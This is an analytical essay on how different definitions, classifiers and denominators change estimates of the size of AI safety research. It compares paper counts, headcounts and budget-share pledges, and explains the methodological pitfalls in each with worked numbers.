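Changing the definition of AI safety can change the apparent size of the field many times over. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research trends, estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked for AI safety research published up to November 2023 and finished with 383 papers. Both groups took a broad view of AI safety.

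### 45,000 papers or 383

ETO counts research that aims to ensure AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. This covers work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment and monitoring. It usually leaves out research agendas, most work on privacy, and arguments about what fairness means. An article on how AI might eventually destabilise some governments wouldn't count, because the effect is too indirect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set much of the field's technical agenda, but a strict reading of the rule might exclude it because it is a research agenda.

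To apply the definition, ETO staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. They then wrote rough automatic rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were correct for at least 74 percent of the articles they flagged. They used these rules to train a classifier, which sorted all the English-language AI articles in ETO's database. ETO warns that the results are estimates.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for papers that mentioned AI along with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This gave 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references to and from 11 influential ones. They kept about one in seven, dropping papers that weren't mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation didn't include a need for safe AI, and papers whose lessons applied to only one use.

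The largest group of remaining papers was about noise and outliers, such as corrupted inputs that make a classifier fail. The smallest group was about undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that people are wrong to associate it mainly with extinction.

The review's search terms helped produce this result. In machine learning, "robust" often means able to cope with noise, so a search for "robust" will find many papers about noise. The review also left out the online forums where many people who worry about extinction publish, as it acknowledges. It is good evidence that a lot of ordinary engineering fits the name "AI safety", but weak evidence about how common such work is compared with work on catastrophes. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*,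 Kasirzadeh later drops some of the review's caution by calling all 383 papers peer-reviewed, where the review has "primarily".

For their later study of the divide between safety and ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added 1,397 papers from 35 organisations and from individual researchers, which brought the total to 1,780. The additions included both new papers and older ones that the first search had missed, so the increase doesn't measure growth. They compared these papers with 1,770 on AI ethics, which were all the papers published at two ethics conferences. The near-equal totals don't measure the relative size of the fields, because the ethics total leaves out papers published elsewhere. Silva found that about two-thirds of ethics papers at ten leading conferences appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences.

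Even one organisation's counts may not be comparable from year to year. ETO's Research Almanac now lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, and gives this as 21 percent of the total. That implies a total of

11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,000

In ETO's earlier data, 30 percent of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. The newer data include about 1,700 fewer American articles. Moving the six-year window forward by one year can hardly explain that drop, since the newer data also show American output growing by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. Something else must have changed, perhaps the database, the classifier or the records of where authors work. Part of the difference between the totals of 45,000 and 56,000 may therefore not reflect a change in how much research people did.

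### About 1,100 people

Another way to measure the field is to count the people in it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 others, mostly in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese included organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contribute significantly to it. The total is therefore a rough count of people who work on catastrophic risk, though it also includes people who research jailbreaks and robustness. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, then made an "intuitive guess" at its headcount.

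These can't be the people who wrote most of ETO's articles. ETO's total comes to about 7,500 articles a year. If McAleese's 600 technical workers had all been in the field throughout, each would have had to produce

7,500 / 600 = 12.5 articles a year

without sharing any of them. Most of the authors in ETO's count must work somewhere that McAleese's list doesn't cover.

One reader, an academic, objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and so missed researchers who work on safety full time without using the label. Another reader thought some entries were too high. McAleese had counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who worked there guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. Under that narrower definition, the count would fall to about six.

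The trend is uncertain too. In 2022 McAleese estimated a total of 400 people, but the 2025 list includes more organisations, so some of the apparent growth comes from a more thorough search. The 2025 method also assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff, which overstates the early headcounts and understates the growth since then. McAleese's figure for 2015 was about 50 people, but a reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30.

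The columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. McAleese's guesses for technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic total 85, far fewer than such a flight can carry, though several readers thought the guesses were low. The count depends more on whether it includes the people who secure the companies' computers or deal with abusive users, since there could easily be enough of them to fill the flight.

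### Who works with whom

Roytburg's December 2025 study of collaboration between safety and ethics researchers began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and a language model then removed papers that weren't mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442.

The keywords also determined each paper's label:

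score = safety keywords found / all keywords found

Papers that scored 1 were classified as "pure" safety (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 as "pure" ethics (2,959), and those in between as mixed (609). The safety list included general words such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on racial bias could be classified as mixed because its abstract mentioned validation.

Roytburg scored authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors of the same type. But the scoring method itself creates some of this separation. If Ana has written only pure safety papers, anyone who has written a paper with her has at least one pure safety paper and can't count as a pure ethics author. So a pure safety author can never have a pure ethics co-author. If an ethicist and a safety researcher write a paper together, at least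 one of them is classified as mixed.

To check that the separation wasn't due to chance, Roytburg compared the real network with versions with shuffled author labels. In the shuffled versions, Ana's co-authors could have any label. Those versions lack the built-in separation, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1 percent that separation explains. A better test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

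Other results are also less striking than they first appear. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities. With shuffled labels, the figure is still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide. Roytburg also measured what share of author pairs were linked by a chain of at most five collaborations. The share was 16.9 percent for pairs with one author from each field, 23.6 percent for pairs within safety, and 15 percent for pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

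This means that 83.1 percent isn't a reliable measure of how deep the split between the two communities is, but it doesn't show that they collaborate well. Few papers use both vocabularies, and people in both fields describe a split.

### A result built into the rules

Silva is more open about this kind of problem. *Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, describes its finding that research on race belongs to ethics as "partly true by construction", because its classification rules put papers on social bias in language models under ethics unless they study bias mainly as a safety problem in advanced models.

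Suppose 100 papers test whether chatbots stereotype Black users, and two of them treat this mainly as a safety problem in advanced models. Under Silva's rules, those two are safety research and the other 98 are ethics, but under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, all 100 could be safety research if they aim to reduce harm. Someone could therefore read the same papers and report either that safety researchers almost ignore race or that they study it a lot.

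The narrow rule matches the definition that AI companies use when they decide which risks require action, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know what that definition leaves out. Silva also offers three measures presented as independent of the labels. The first, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on them, because the rules decide which papers are safety papers. The other two, the vocabulary that abstracts use for racial harm and where the work is published, are better. Three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 papers that focused on race, but only 2.5 percent of all the papers in the study. Changing the rules for social bias wouldn't change where those papers were published.

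Silva also checked the labels against Roytburg's, using 4,317 papers included in both studies. Silva's first screening matched 81 percent of Roytburg's ethics labels but only 27 percent of the safety labels. Of the papers Roytburg labeled safety, another 31 percent were classified as reliability research, 32 percent as general machine learning, and most of the rest as ethics. As a result, Roytburg found about as many safety papers as ethics papers, while Silva found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

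Silva's claim that safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers against 1,213, depends on how borderline papers are classified. If 35 of the safety papers had been classified as ethics instead, ethics would still have been ahead. The rapid growth in safety papers since 2020 depends much less on these borderline cases.

Silva defines safety in terms of catastrophe and highly capable systems, yet only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability accounted for 761. An interpretability researcher may well hope to prevent a catastrophe, so counting papers by aim rather than topic could give a very different answer. Silva also left out preprints and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

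### A third of the budget

The definition matters more when someone promises to spend a fixed share of a budget on safety. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on big AI companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power it was promised.

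The two percentages aren't comparable. The researchers wanted a share of the whole research budget for a broad set of goals, and OpenAI promised a share of its existing computing power for a narrow one. "So far" makes a big difference at a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles this every year. Over four years it has

100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 unit-years

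A fifth of the original 100 units, used for all four years, comes to 80 unit-years, or about 5 percent of the total. A fifth of the total would have been 300 unit-years.

The numerator is just as flexible. Imagine a laboratory with a research budget of $1 billion:

| What the laboratory pays for | Cost | Safety share if this row and those above count |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and research on keeping control of models | $30 million | 3% |
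| Content filtering and monitoring for misuse | $70 million | 10% |
| Security, including protection of model weights | $80 million | 18% |
| Reliability, such as fewer errors on unusual inputs | $120 million | 30% |
| Training models to follow instructions | $50 million | 35% |
| Making models more capable | $650 million | – |

The laboratory spends 3 percent or 35 percent of its budget on safety, depending on the definition. At 35 percent, it already spends the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for. ETO's definition would probably include everything above the last row except security, for a total of 27 percent. Someone who cares only about catastrophes would count the first row and perhaps part of the security budget, since a stolen model could help a terrorist. The laboratory could also meet a new pledge without spending more, by moving its reliability engineers into a department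 called "safety".

Which rows should count depends on what the pledge is for. If it is meant to reduce harm from AI in general, there is a good case for counting reliability, because unreliable medical software can kill people. If it is meant to make companies fund work that the market neglects, reliability probably shouldn't count, because customers already pay for it. The second test is hard for outsiders to apply, because a company would protect its model weights to some extent anyway, and only the company knows how much more it spent because of the pledge.

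### What a count should disclose

Anyone who publishes a count of AI safety work should explain how they handled borderline cases, because a one-sentence definition won't settle them. ETO does this well, with a long list of what it normally includes and excludes. A company that makes a spending pledge could do the same by publishing its version of the table above, with each cost in only one row, so readers can add up the rows they care about.

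The percentage also depends on the denominator. Under ETO's broad definition, safety is about 2 percent of AI research, while under Silva's narrow one it is 6.4 percent of papers in 2025. Silva's figure is higher despite the narrower definition because ETO divides by all the AI research in its database over six years, while Silva divides by one year's papers at ten leading conferences.

Silva had a second language model repeat the classification. The two models' classifications matched 98 percent of the time on which papers to keep at the first screening, but agreement was only moderate, after allowing for chance, on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for it to stay in the study. The totals are therefore less certain than the exact figure of 2,182 suggests.

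The most useful thing to publish is the list of organisations and their headcounts. With McAleese's list, a reader who doesn't think the European AI Office does AI safety work can subtract its 50 people. Another reader noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other, a mistake nobody could have found from the total of 600 alone.
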